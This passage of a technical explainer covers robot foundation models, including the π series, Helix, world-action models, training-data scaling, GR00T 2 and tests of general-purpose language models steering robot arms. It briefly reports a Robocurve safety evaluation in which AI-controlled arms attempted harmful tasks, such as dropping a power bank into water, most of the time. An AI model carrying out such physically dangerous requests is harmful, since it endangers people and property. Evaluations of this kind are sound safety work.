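A simplified example of the choice at the pan reduces the whole trajectory to one number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and assumes that the network has learned its task perfectly. If the noise starts at 0.6, the first prediction points towards 0, the average of the two options, because pure noise contains no clue about the side. After four steps the value has fallen to 0.42. But a mixture at 0.42 is more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the network's predictions increasingly favour the right. The value rises to 0.48 after six steps, 0.73 after eight and 1.00 after ten. Noise starting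 at −0.6 would follow the mirror image of this path and end at −1. The random starting point decides the side, and the arm practically never ends up aiming for the middle.

π0 runs hundreds of numbers through this process together. Each movement in the chunk can depend on all the others, which helps keep the arm from starting to the left and finishing on the right.

Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages. The first used over 10,000 hours of recordings from many robots, including clumsy attempts and recoveries from mistakes. The second used a smaller set of smooth, consistent demonstrations of a particular task, from about five hours for the simplest tasks to more than 100 for the hardest. They argue that good demonstrations alone don't teach a robot to recover from mistakes, because such demonstrations contain hardly any.

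The first stage also reduced the data needed for a new task. After fine-tuning on one hour of recordings of putting a plastic container into a microwave, π0 scored much higher than competing methods, but with five hours of recordings it scored about the same. These scores give partial credit and come from ten trials each, so only large differences are informative. A smaller model that Black and colleagues built without a pretrained vision-language model followed instructions less accurately, though they acknowledge the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

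### What π0.5 and its successors changed

π0 worked better on long tasks when a person or a second model told it the next step. π0.5 (April 2025) made such steps a regular part of the model's input. If the task is to clean the kitchen, the network also receives a text such as "open the fridge door", which changes as the work proceeds. This brings part of the planner's job into the policy. According to Physical Intelligence, π0.5 could tidy a kitchen or bedroom that was not in its training data.

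In May 2025 the company changed how the two parts of the network learn. An action expert starts with random weights, and its early errors can disturb the pretrained language model it is attached to. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the solution, called "knowledge insulation". During training, the action expert's errors are used to adjust its own weights but not the language model's. The language model instead learns to predict the robot's movements as tokens, much as RT-2 did, which is the same kind of prediction used in its training on text. A tokenizer called FAST packs each chunk of movements into fewer tokens. The action expert produces the movements that the robot carries out.

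All these models learned by copying. *π*0.6* (2025) started with π0.6, an improved version of π0.5, and added reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. The method, RECAP, uses recordings of demonstrations, the robot's attempts, and moments when a person stepped in to correct it. A second network, the value function, estimates how well the attempt is going at each moment.

Suppose the value function estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Before the robot reaches for a cup, the estimate is 100. Fifty steps later it should be 50. If it is 40, the reach went ten steps better than expected and is labeled "good". If the gripper misses and the estimate rises to 130, the reach went 80 steps worse and is labeled "bad". The policy then trains on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, that input is always "good".

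The robot can therefore learn from a failed grasp without imitating it. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on reinforcement learning for VLAs, notes that the method needs only ordinary supervised training and that developers can repeat it with each new batch of attempts. However, the method depends on an accurate value function. If the function scores a closed gripper as a successful grasp even when the gripper has missed the cup, the policy will learn to treat the miss as a success.

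Developers can also exaggerate the effect of the "good" label, just as the first SIMA exaggerated the effect of its instructions. But *π*0.6* warns that strong exaggeration pushes the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

### π0.7

π0.7 (April 2026) was the newest numbered model on Physical Intelligence's own list at the end of October 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert, and it can draw on a history of earlier camera frames. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training method more than the architecture.

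Recordings from many people, robots and earlier policies show the same task done quickly and slowly, and sometimes badly. A network that can't distinguish these attempts will learn a mediocre mixture of them, and this problem grows with the amount of data. Ai and colleagues therefore extended the single good-or-bad label into a description of each recording. It gives the length of the attempt in steps of 500, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. At run time, an operator can request a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

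The description can also include a picture of the goal. For example, an image of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to take hold of it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these pictures from the current camera views, one per camera. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the description so that π0.7 can also work without them.

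π0.7's developers report that it operated an espresso machine about as well as specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. They also describe a new way to teach it. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The developers then use the recorded instructions to train a version of the model that supplies the steps itself. The instructions don't teach the robot new movements, so this method works only if π0.7 can already perform something close to each step.

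Other companies can now adapt these models to their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model and run it in the cloud. Running a policy remotely adds delay, though in the tests of π0 it added only 13 milliseconds over a Wi-Fi connection to a nearby computer.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

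RT-2 shows why a single large network is awkward for a robot, because the version that did best with unfamiliar symbols was also the slowest. Interpreting a kitchen benefits from a large network and can be done slowly, but handling a slippery cup requires quick corrections, which a much smaller network can compute.

Many developers therefore connect a slow network to a fast one. Figure's Helix 02 (January 2026), the system that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, has three layers:

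| Layer | Job | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 2 | interprets the scene and the instruction, and orders the steps | a few times a second (7–9 in the first Helix) |
| System 1 | turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions for the whole body | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | turns those targets into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced | 1,000 times a second |

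If System 2 runs eight times a second, System 1 issues 25 sets of targets for each System 2 output, and System 0 issues five commands for each set. The robot can therefore respond to a touch at the fingertips without waiting for System 2 to process another image. The small drone described earlier uses the same arrangement, except that here learned networks have replaced most of the hand-written software.

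The layers also communicate differently from SayCan's planner and controller. SayCan's planner passes on a skill's name in words. In the first Helix, the slow network passed the fast one a list of numbers, and Figure trained the two together so that the numbers could carry details that are hard to put into words, such as where along the rim to pinch a cup. But people can't read these numbers, so researchers can't easily locate a failure the way they did in the RoboMME test, by substituting correct steps.

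A high control rate doesn't make a robot skilful. If System 1 sends the hand to the wrong place, System 0 will still move it there smoothly. Most of the dexterity has to come from what System 1, the middle layer, has learned.

### World-action models

A VLA learns which movement to make, but its training doesn't require it to predict what the movement will do. If it pushes a cup, nothing in the loss depends on whether the cup slides or tips over. A rival design, the world-action model, adds this. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes such models as predicting future observations and the robot's actions jointly:

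- a VLA learns p(actions | images, instruction)
- a world-action model learns p(future images, actions | images, instruction)

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero, which compresses recent camera frames into smaller arrays of numbers and combines them with the instruction and the robot's joint readings. From these inputs and random noise, one transformer predicts both the upcoming video frames and the robot's upcoming movements. It does this by flow matching, which π0 uses for movements alone. Separate decoders then convert the predictions into pictures and commands.

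After the robot moves, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with the real ones from the camera. Otherwise, it would base each prediction on the one before. If it had predicted a cup in the gripper but the real cup had slipped, all later predictions would still show the cup in the gripper.

The main argument for this design is that video shows how things move. Captions and questions about photographs taught RT-2 what objects are, but no new motions. A video of someone turning a cup upside down shows the whole motion, though it doesn't record joint angles. One drawback is the computation required, since a few frames of video contain far more numbers than a chunk of movements. A predicted video can also look right but be physically wrong, and no video directly shows how hard the fingers are pressing.

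Developers can also combine the two designs. π0.7 is a VLA, but its goal pictures come from a model trained partly on videos of people. That model shows only the end of each step, and the VLA generates the actions to reach it.

### Reaching the right object and failing to move it

A VLA can fail a task by choosing the wrong cup or by choosing the right one and dropping it, and a success rate counts both the same way. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these failures in *From Intention to Execution*, using 50 simulated tasks, most of which involve putting one object on another. They recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot finished the task. Each model attempted each task 72 times.

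| Model | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, trained only on the test robot's data | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, pretrained on many robots, then fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Fang and colleagues call the drop from the first column to the last the "intention-action gap". The fine-tuned π0 went to the right object in most attempts, failed to grasp it in about a third of those, and then failed to complete the task in almost half of the attempts where it had grasped the object. Octo, the only model here that isn't built on a vision-language model, was much worse at finding the object. It is also by far the smallest, so its lack of vision-language pretraining may not be the only reason.

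The first column can overstate how often a model chose the carrot, because it includes cases where the gripper only passed near the carrot on its way to something else. But this can't explain the large drop between grasping and finishing for every model.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is more basic than a failure to generalise to new conditions, which is mainly how they present it. On the original tasks, which used familiar objects and simple commands, the fine-tuned π0 came close to the right object in 99% of attempts but completed only 47.6%. With an unfamiliar object, it completed 49.3%. An object's shape evidently mattered more than whether the robot had practised with it, since the models generally grasped a drinks can, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it.

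When the researchers changed only where the object should go, the grasp success rate sometimes changed by as much as 40%, even though picking up a carrot is the same movement whether it then goes on a plate or a keyboard. A separate controller with a fixed grasping skill wouldn't have this problem, but when one network does everything, any change in the input can affect any part of the movement.

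The table also shows that π0 did better when trained only on the test robot's recordings than when first trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, such pretraining generally helped, so its effect seems to depend on the robot and the task.

### What fine-tuning does to language knowledge

The same study tested how much of the language model's understanding remains after robot training. Rewording a command without changing the task made failures more common. When the command described an object by its appearance, for example "a purple object" for an aubergine, the fine-tuned π0 still went to the right object almost as often (95.5% instead of 99%), but its success rate fell from 59.8% to 43.1%. When the command also mentioned an object to leave alone, its success rate fell from 46.5% to 22.2%.

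The models did worse when a riddle was combined with a distraction. Asked for the "rabbit's favorite vegetables", they could usually find the carrot, but when a toy bunny was also on the table, the fine-tuned π0 in particular often went for the bunny. A real orange next to the orange juice misled all of the models when they were asked for the juice. Fang and colleagues then gave similar scenes and questions to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 started from, without any robot training. PaliGemma showed considerable understanding of them, so at least some of the failures seem to come from the robot training.

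This is a plausible result of fine-tuning on robot data alone. Most commands in such data follow a template like "put the carrot on the plate", and a network can predict the recorded movements well without using subtler features of the text. The weights that handled negation or riddles can then change without raising the training loss.

RT-2's joint training and Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation both address this, and Fang and colleagues' test provides some support for the first. When the verbs changed, the success rate of Magma, which was trained jointly on robot and vision-language data, fell by only two points, compared with nine and ten for the two versions of π0. But Magma had completed only 29% of those tasks before the change, so its success rate had less room to fall. The study covers one simulated robot and models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well insulation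 works in the newer π models.

Another of its experiments suggests that preserving the language model's knowledge may not be enough. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 again with reworded versions of the commands. Unfamiliar verbs then no longer affected which object it approached, but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1% because the new wording disturbed its movements. Insulation protects the language model's weights from the action expert, but the action expert still has to learn that two differently worded commands call for the same movement.

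## Training data and transfer between robots

Every policy in the previous section learned from recordings of movement, which are scarce. Language models train on text that people had already written for their own reasons, in the same form the model must produce. But people don't record their joint angles or finger forces when they put a cup into a dishwasher, and a robot with a different arm couldn't use those measurements directly. Developers therefore have to make their own data or find a substitute.

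### What robots can learn from

Teleoperation provides the most direct data, because the recorded commands are already in the format the policy must output. But each hour of data takes an hour of both operator and robot time. *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper on an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, cites the cost and slowness of collecting real humanoid data as a reason to look for other sources.

A person can record training data without a robot by using a handheld two-finger gripper fitted with a camera. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video. The person can record in any kitchen, and the recording can be used to train any robot with a similar gripper. However, a human arm may move the gripper along a path that the robot's arm can't follow.

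Recordings from other robots contain real commands, but for a different body. Simulation can produce almost unlimited practice, but its usefulness depends on how accurately it models physics. Video of people is the most plentiful source but the least directly usable for training a policy, because it contains no commands and shows a hand instead of a gripper.

Some developers now record video specifically to train robots. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7, a later model in the same series, on recordings of people who wore cameras on their heads and wrists, along with hand-tracking data. These recordings capture much of the movement that an ordinary YouTube clip leaves out.

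### The 100,000-year data gap

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that robots have nowhere near as much training data as large language models. He says a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train those models.

Someone who reads 240 words a minute without stopping gets through about 126 million words a year (240 × 60 × 24 × 365), or about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years. That period is 876 million hours long. A thousand operators who each steered a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need 438 years to record that many hours of robot data.

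Goldberg doesn't think the other sources close the gap. Ordinary video doesn't contain the detailed motions, and reconstructing three dimensions from a flat picture is hard. Simulation works for running and backflips but, in his view, not for useful work with the hands. He expects robots to need more data than language models because their task is more complex. In September 2025 he concluded that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within two, five or even ten years.

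The comparison depends on measuring both kinds of data in human time, which is a fairly arbitrary choice. Measured in bytes, robots already have more data than language models. At six bytes a word, 12.6 trillion words take up about 76 terabytes, the same as 21,000 hours of compressed video at one megabyte a second, and NVIDIA has trained one robot model on about 19 times as much video. But most of those bytes show a kitchen that hardly changes from one frame to the next. A better measure would be how much a recording teaches about movement, which neither time nor bytes can show.

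The comparison also leaves out pretraining. RT-2 and π0 started from models that had already learned from web text and images, so their robot data didn't have to teach them what a cup is. The figure of 100,000 years is at most a guess about what current training methods need. It can't be the minimum for every learner, because a child learns to handle cups within a few years.

Goldberg proposes that engineers get around the data shortage by using conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then collecting data while it works. Waymo does this with its robotaxis, and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does it with machines that sort packages. How fast the gap closes then depends on how soon robots become useful enough to fund their own data collection. However, this approach favours narrow jobs such as parcel sorting, and even a million hours of data from that work may do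 little to help a robot handle cups.

### Why simulated practice suits walking

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, and a fall damages no hardware. For walking, the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, plus a few contacts between the feet and the ground. The policy can rely mostly on joint readings and a balance sensor, so unrealistic images matter less. The reward is also simple, such as moving forward without falling.

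Developers can't know the exact friction of every floor, so they vary friction, weight and motor strength between simulated attempts. This method, called domain randomisation, produces a policy that works across the whole range, which probably includes the real floor. The resulting gait is cautious, but this is a minor drawback for a walking robot.

Caution is less useful for gripping. If each of two fingers presses a cup with force F and the coefficient of friction is μ, friction can support a weight of up to 2μF. A 300-gram cup weighs 2.9 newtons, so each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons when μ is 0.5, and with 5.9 when the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25. A policy trained only on the dry cup may drop the wet one. A policy trained on both can learn to squeeze hard every time, but then it may crush a paper cup. To handle all three well, the policy has to detect during the grasp which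 kind of cup it is holding, and the simulator has to accurately reproduce the evidence it uses to do so.

Simulation also requires someone to build each scene. A walking policy can train on the same simulated ground for weeks, but every new household task needs objects with the right shape, weight and stiffness, and a reward function that detects success. NVIDIA, which sells simulation tools for robots, lists this manual engineering and the mismatch between simulation and reality as drawbacks of simulated data. Its DreamGen system generates training data with a model that predicts video, which avoids building each scene by hand but can introduce the physical errors such models make.

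Goldberg's case against using simulation to teach robots to handle objects has weakened since 2025. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA announcement, describes researchers using simulation to train robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. NVIDIA's newer physics software can also model cloth, cables and hands with many joints. The company MicroAGI uses it to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables by reinforcement learning. But a cable and its socket have known shapes, which makes them easier to simulate than a sink full of unfamiliar dishes.

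### Pooling data from different robots

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration led by Google DeepMind, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a common format to test whether laboratories could share their data. The small RT-1 network, trained on this mixture, succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had a lot of data, the network did worse when trained on the mixture than when trained on that robot's data alone, presumably because it was too small to absorb all the data.

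The larger RT-2 network gave clearer evidence of transfer. The researchers tested a Google robot on skills that appeared only in the recordings of a different arm. With the pooled data, it succeeded in about 76% of trials, compared with 27% for the original RT-2. Without the other arm's recordings, the success rate fell to 43%. Much of the gain therefore came from those recordings.

A 2025 study at Toyota Research Institute found that policies pretrained on many tasks could learn complex new tasks with a fraction of the data needed by policies trained from scratch on one task. The comparison did not show which parts of the pretraining helped.

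### Which data help

Lin, Arora and colleagues at the same institute examined that question in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. They trained 89 policies with the same basic design, a vision-language model with a flow-matching network attached, but varied the training data. They started with 523 hours of data for the robot they wanted to control, a pair of Franka arms, and added various combinations of 1,150 hours from other robots, 2,271 hours of video of people and 50 million examples of images with text. They ran the policies about 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on real arms.

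| Added training data | Effect in new conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Images with questions and answers | Clear improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own movements | Clear improvement |
| Recordings from other robots | Clear improvement, mainly if used before the target robot's data |
| Written descriptions of videos of people | Clear improvement |
| Movement codes inferred from video | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
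| Robot movements as FAST tokens | No gain, and worse on unseen tasks |
| Robot movements as a shorter code | No significant gain |

"New conditions" here means changed lighting and backgrounds, tasks absent from training, and unfamiliar objects or wording. None of the additions made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policy had already been trained on. Similarly, web data helped RT-2 with new objects but not with familiar tasks.

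Lin and colleagues used human video in two ways. In one, a network compressed the change between video frames into a code to replace the missing command. In the other, a language model described the video in words. The descriptions helped, but the codes mostly didn't, so the policies seem to have learned more from the video about objects and situations than about how a hand moves. Lin and colleagues didn't try extracting detailed finger movements, which might be more useful.

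The negative result for FAST tokens is surprising, because Physical Intelligence uses them to train its newer π models. The amount of training data may explain the difference. FAST did significantly better when Lin and colleagues added data from other robots than when they used only their own data, and Physical Intelligence has far more data than they used in either case.

The policy that combined all the useful additions performed best, succeeding in 72.6% of simulated trials on unseen tasks, although these tasks used familiar objects and surroundings. On the real arms, it averaged 69.4% on a partial-credit score for following instructions.

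Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned this policy on three long tasks with 200 demonstrations each: packing a string bag, adding ingredients to a soup and putting away clean dishes. The tasks averaged 13 steps and about a minute and a half. The policy completed 90.2% of the work on average, again counting partial credit. Lin and colleagues report a 42.9% improvement over a policy trained only on the one task, which puts that policy at about 47% if they mean percentage points and 63% if they mean a relative gain. Each policy attempted each task 30 times, so the difference is well beyond chance on either reading.

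The single-task policies failed mostly because they were too imprecise to align a cap with its bottle or grasp a transparent cup. All the policies were trained on the same demonstrations of these tasks, so this is some of the better evidence that broad pretraining improves the movements themselves. One of the tasks was to insert a wine glass into a rack, so Goldberg's claim that no robot could pick up a wine glass was too sweeping, though this robot needed 200 demonstrations of the task.

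### More hours of human movement

Companies have tested much larger collections than Toyota's. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported training its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation recordings. As the pretraining data grew, the model's error in predicting movements on new tasks fell along a power law, a pattern that had encouraged developers to scale up language models. Networks with about a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. These are the company's own results, and they mainly concern prediction error, which only weakly predicted task success in tests of SIMA and of Google's robot policies.

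NVIDIA instead measured task performance, and found that increasing GR00T N1.7's training data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video more than doubled average task completion. NVIDIA calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity. The trend is encouraging, but further gains will require a lot more data if a doubling takes nearly twenty times the video.

GR00T 2 (November 2026) goes much further. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), it was trained on 402,730 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, 10,184 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. That is about 50 years of recordings, less than three of them from robots. GR00T 2 is a world-action model, so it can learn to predict what happens next even in video that has no robot commands.

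To test whether the human video helped, NVIDIA trained versions of the model with different amounts of it, from none to the full set. On 72 tasks with Dexter, a robot with two many-fingered hands, the score rose from 50% to 70%. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) calls this a success rate, but 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, describes it as a measure of progress, which would mean that unfinished attempts earned credit. Either way, the comparison answers part of Goldberg's objection by showing that video without robot commands can improve a real robot's handling of objects, at least when people record it from their own viewpoint for this purpose.

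NVIDIA also reports that GR00T 2 can learn a particular task from people. It succeeded 65% of the time at lining a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetting the paper, having learned this task only from human demonstrations. Using a YAM arm, which has a two-finger gripper, it assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after learning the task only from handheld-gripper recordings. 易 points out that the model still needs some general movement data from the robot it will control.

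### Zero, one and five demonstrations

The best-known GR00T 2 result covers 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. It succeeded in an average of 40% of attempts without demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five. According to Infobae, the five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning π0 for a new task required at least an hour of recordings and often much more.

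However, Infobae, citing TechRepublic, also reports that NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. This makes the 95% figure close to meaningless as an estimate for a new task, because the average leaves out the tasks on which the model did worse. The 40% figure is probably inflated too, since tasks that a model learns easily are likely to be ones it can partly do already.

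The result still has some value despite the selection. One demonstration raised the success rate by 31 points, which is hard to explain, even for favourable tasks, unless the model had already learned most of the movements. The test shows that GR00T 2 can learn at least 50 tasks this quickly, but not how common such tasks are.

Docca presents the zero-demonstration result as 40 of the 50 tasks completed "at least once", which is a generous standard. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

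Some of the failures without demonstrations may stem more from choosing a target than from moving. In a separate test, a reasoning model marked where the robot should grip an object and where to put it down. On short tasks of moving objects, this raised the YAM arm's success rate from 40% to 92% and Dexter's from 30% to 70%, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. The robots could evidently already make many of these movements but failed to select the right ones. This is the reverse of the intention-action gap that Fang and colleagues measured, though moving an object is simpler than most tasks that involve contact.

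According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that GR00T 2 doesn't process touch directly and sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a half-turned screw. More head-camera video is unlikely to fix this, because it shows a hand's movements but very little about what the hand felt. NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights in December 2026, which would let other laboratories test it on tasks that NVIDIA didn't select.

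### Robots that were absent from training

GR00T 2's test used new tasks on a familiar robot, which is a different problem from adapting to a new robot body. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 could adapt to completely new bodies with a few hours of data.

The start-up Dream Labs claims that its world-action model, Dream-1, needs no training data from a new robot to control it. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced the model, which customers connect to their own robot over the internet, from $3 an hour. Members of the team behind DreamZero founded the company. In February 2026, they had found that DreamZero could perform unfamiliar tasks on a YAM arm after 30 minutes of data from that arm, whereas this used to take hundreds of hours or more.

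Dream Labs shows Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. Outside testers in Shenzhen, Paris, Jakarta and elsewhere also ran it on their own robots, with tasks such as pulling out a tissue or stacking two cups, which makes it less likely that Dream-1 works only in the company's own laboratory. But the company describes its simulation clips, up to five for each robot, as "picked", so they can show that Dream-1 transfers to a new robot but not how often it succeeds.

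The company hopes that useful policies for cheap robots will break what it calls a chicken-and-egg problem: people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data from robots that people have bought. This plan resembles Goldberg's, except that it uses a pretrained model instead of conventional engineering to make the first robots useful.

All of this concerns robots with two arms and two-finger grippers. Arm lengths, camera positions and joints may differ between these robots, but the command to close the gripper has much the same effect on each. A five-fingered hand would need many commands that have no counterpart on a two-finger gripper.

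## General-purpose language models that move robots directly

GR00T 2, Dream-1 and the π models learned to move from recordings of movement. In 2026, researchers also began to get useful robot movements from general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra. In the planner systems described earlier, such a model chose a step and another component worked out the movement. In the newer work, the language model also chooses where the gripper goes, and ordinary software converts that position into joint angles.

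### Programs written by the model

A language model can write a program to run a robot, so the model itself doesn't have to respond many times a second. *Code as Policies* took this approach in 2022, but its programs relied on ready-made functions for jobs such as finding an object or picking one up. CaP-X, a test framework from Nvidia, UC Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, examines how much those functions matter. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best models failed without functions designed by people. The gap closed with methods such as giving the model more computation while it works.

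An engineer who writes a grasping function solves the geometry of the grip in advance, so the model can use it with one line of code. Without that function, the model has to work out where the fingers should go, what angle they should approach from and how far they should close.

### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of connecting a language model to a robot. The Anthropic team tested twelve models from five companies, including its own, mostly in simulation.

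| Control method | What the language model supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Direct control | A motor force or a hand movement at every step |
| Code | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands |
| Training | A reward function, a network and a training schedule for a new policy |
| Supervision | Commands for an already trained policy, or corrections to its movements |

The same model's performance varied greatly with the method. Legged robots were the hardest to control directly because they fall over without constant correction. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control would take about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulator during each call, so the results show what the models might do if they were much faster. Even with the pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could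 keep a four-legged Unitree Go2 balanced but couldn't make it stand up, and no model ever got the Unitree G1 humanoid off the floor.

Code worked better on the Go2. Three Claude models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show that the balance was stable. A finished program can run as fast as the robot needs without calling the model again. But the model has to anticipate what the robot will encounter, because the program can respond only in ways the model has written into it.

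When the robot had a pre-trained walking policy, a model only had to set its speed and turning rate. The models could complete simple navigation tasks this way, but they often lost track of the robot's position. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write the whole sequence of commands in advance. A few practice runs helped every model, and Claude Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded in any trial after twenty practice runs, so they had apparently learned one particular sequence rather than how to plan a route.

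On a physical Go2, none of the models the team tried completed a loop of the office hallways using vision alone. Opus 4.6 once treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark at the centre of the image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it.

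### A robot arm without a trained policy

The researchers didn't pause the simulator for the arm tests, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while waiting for the model's next command. They used LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. At each step, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the objects' coordinates. It then output seven numbers that described the next movement of the hand.

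The best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts at these tasks (5.5%), and several models completed none. Understanding Robots notes that MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, scored 86% on LIBERO. However, the tasks were familiar to MolmoAct, while the general-purpose models had never practised them. When Berman and colleagues made three new tasks from the same kinds of scene, MolmoAct couldn't complete any of them.

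The researchers also let the language models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. This worked far better than direct control, but on the familiar tasks MolmoAct did worse under every language model's supervision than on its own. Performance dropped more under Mythos Preview, the strongest model in July, than under Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because Mythos Preview overrode good movements too often. On the three new tasks, where MolmoAct needed correcting, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

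Some of the difficulty with direct control came from judging distance. Berman and colleagues added a red X to the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to any point and get the name and distance of the object there. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Colour-coded depth images of the whole scene made little difference, although they contain much the same information. Evidently Mythos Preview could often choose a suitable movement when given an exact distance, but couldn't reliably work out that distance from an image.

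Newer models were already getting better at using images. When the researchers replaced images with written descriptions of the scene, older Claude models did better, which suggests they had been getting little from the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were using visual details that the descriptions left out. Longer reasoning made little difference to most of the results.

Anthropic says its models' progress with robot dogs came from general scaling, not from a concerted effort to improve them at robotics. If that is typical, each stronger general-purpose model may also control robots better, whether or not its developer intends it to.

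### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch videos included 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car transmission, which made roboticists wonder whether it could also control a robot. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Understanding Robots called the result after five iterations "astonishingly good". Others posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers or driving a car around a parking lot.

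People tend to post their best runs, so the tests by the independent evaluator Robocurve are more useful. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes Robocurve's equipment as a pair of arms that cost $2,999 each. The language model receives camera images and returns positions for the arms.

One of Robocurve's tasks is to put a block into a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Even if each figure came from only 20 trials, that would be one success against 19, far too large a difference to be luck. But this is a single task, and an easy one, because a block has flat sides and doesn't break, and a bowl leaves plenty of room for error.

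In a report of 18 September, Robocurve tested whether models would refuse dangerous requests, using tasks that involved harder movements. The five tasks included putting a power bank into a pot of water and pouring two containers into one cup. Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted (62%), Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80 (43%), and the specialised model MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71 (8%). An overheated arm ended 25 of the 300 trials, but excluding those hardly changes the figures. On StationeryBench, another Robocurve test, MolmoAct2 completed none of 100 trials.

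This is the opposite of the LIBERO result, probably in part because of the choice of tasks. A VLA usually does best on tasks close to its training data, and few robot recordings include a task like lowering a power bank into a pot. The two tests suggest that the specialised models of 2026 were better at familiar tasks, while the best general-purpose models were better at unfamiliar ones.

The general-purpose models were also very slow. In August, Robocurve gave Claude Opus 5 a task from the start-up Generalist, in which the robot has to remove a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block in it. Opus 5 worked this out and completed the task, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. In Anthropic's July tests, a model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds to answer a request with one or two images, even without extended reasoning. At ten seconds per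 answer, the answers alone take nearly seven minutes in a task with 40 separate movements.

### RoboDojo and the choice of tasks

For a few weeks in September, some reports called Astra the best robot-control model in the world because it briefly led the simulation leaderboard of a benchmark called RoboDojo. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed RoboDojo to test several abilities separately. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot. The developers ran 30 policies on it. For the real tasks, laboratories can test their policies remotely on standard equipment, with the same lighting and scene reset procedure.

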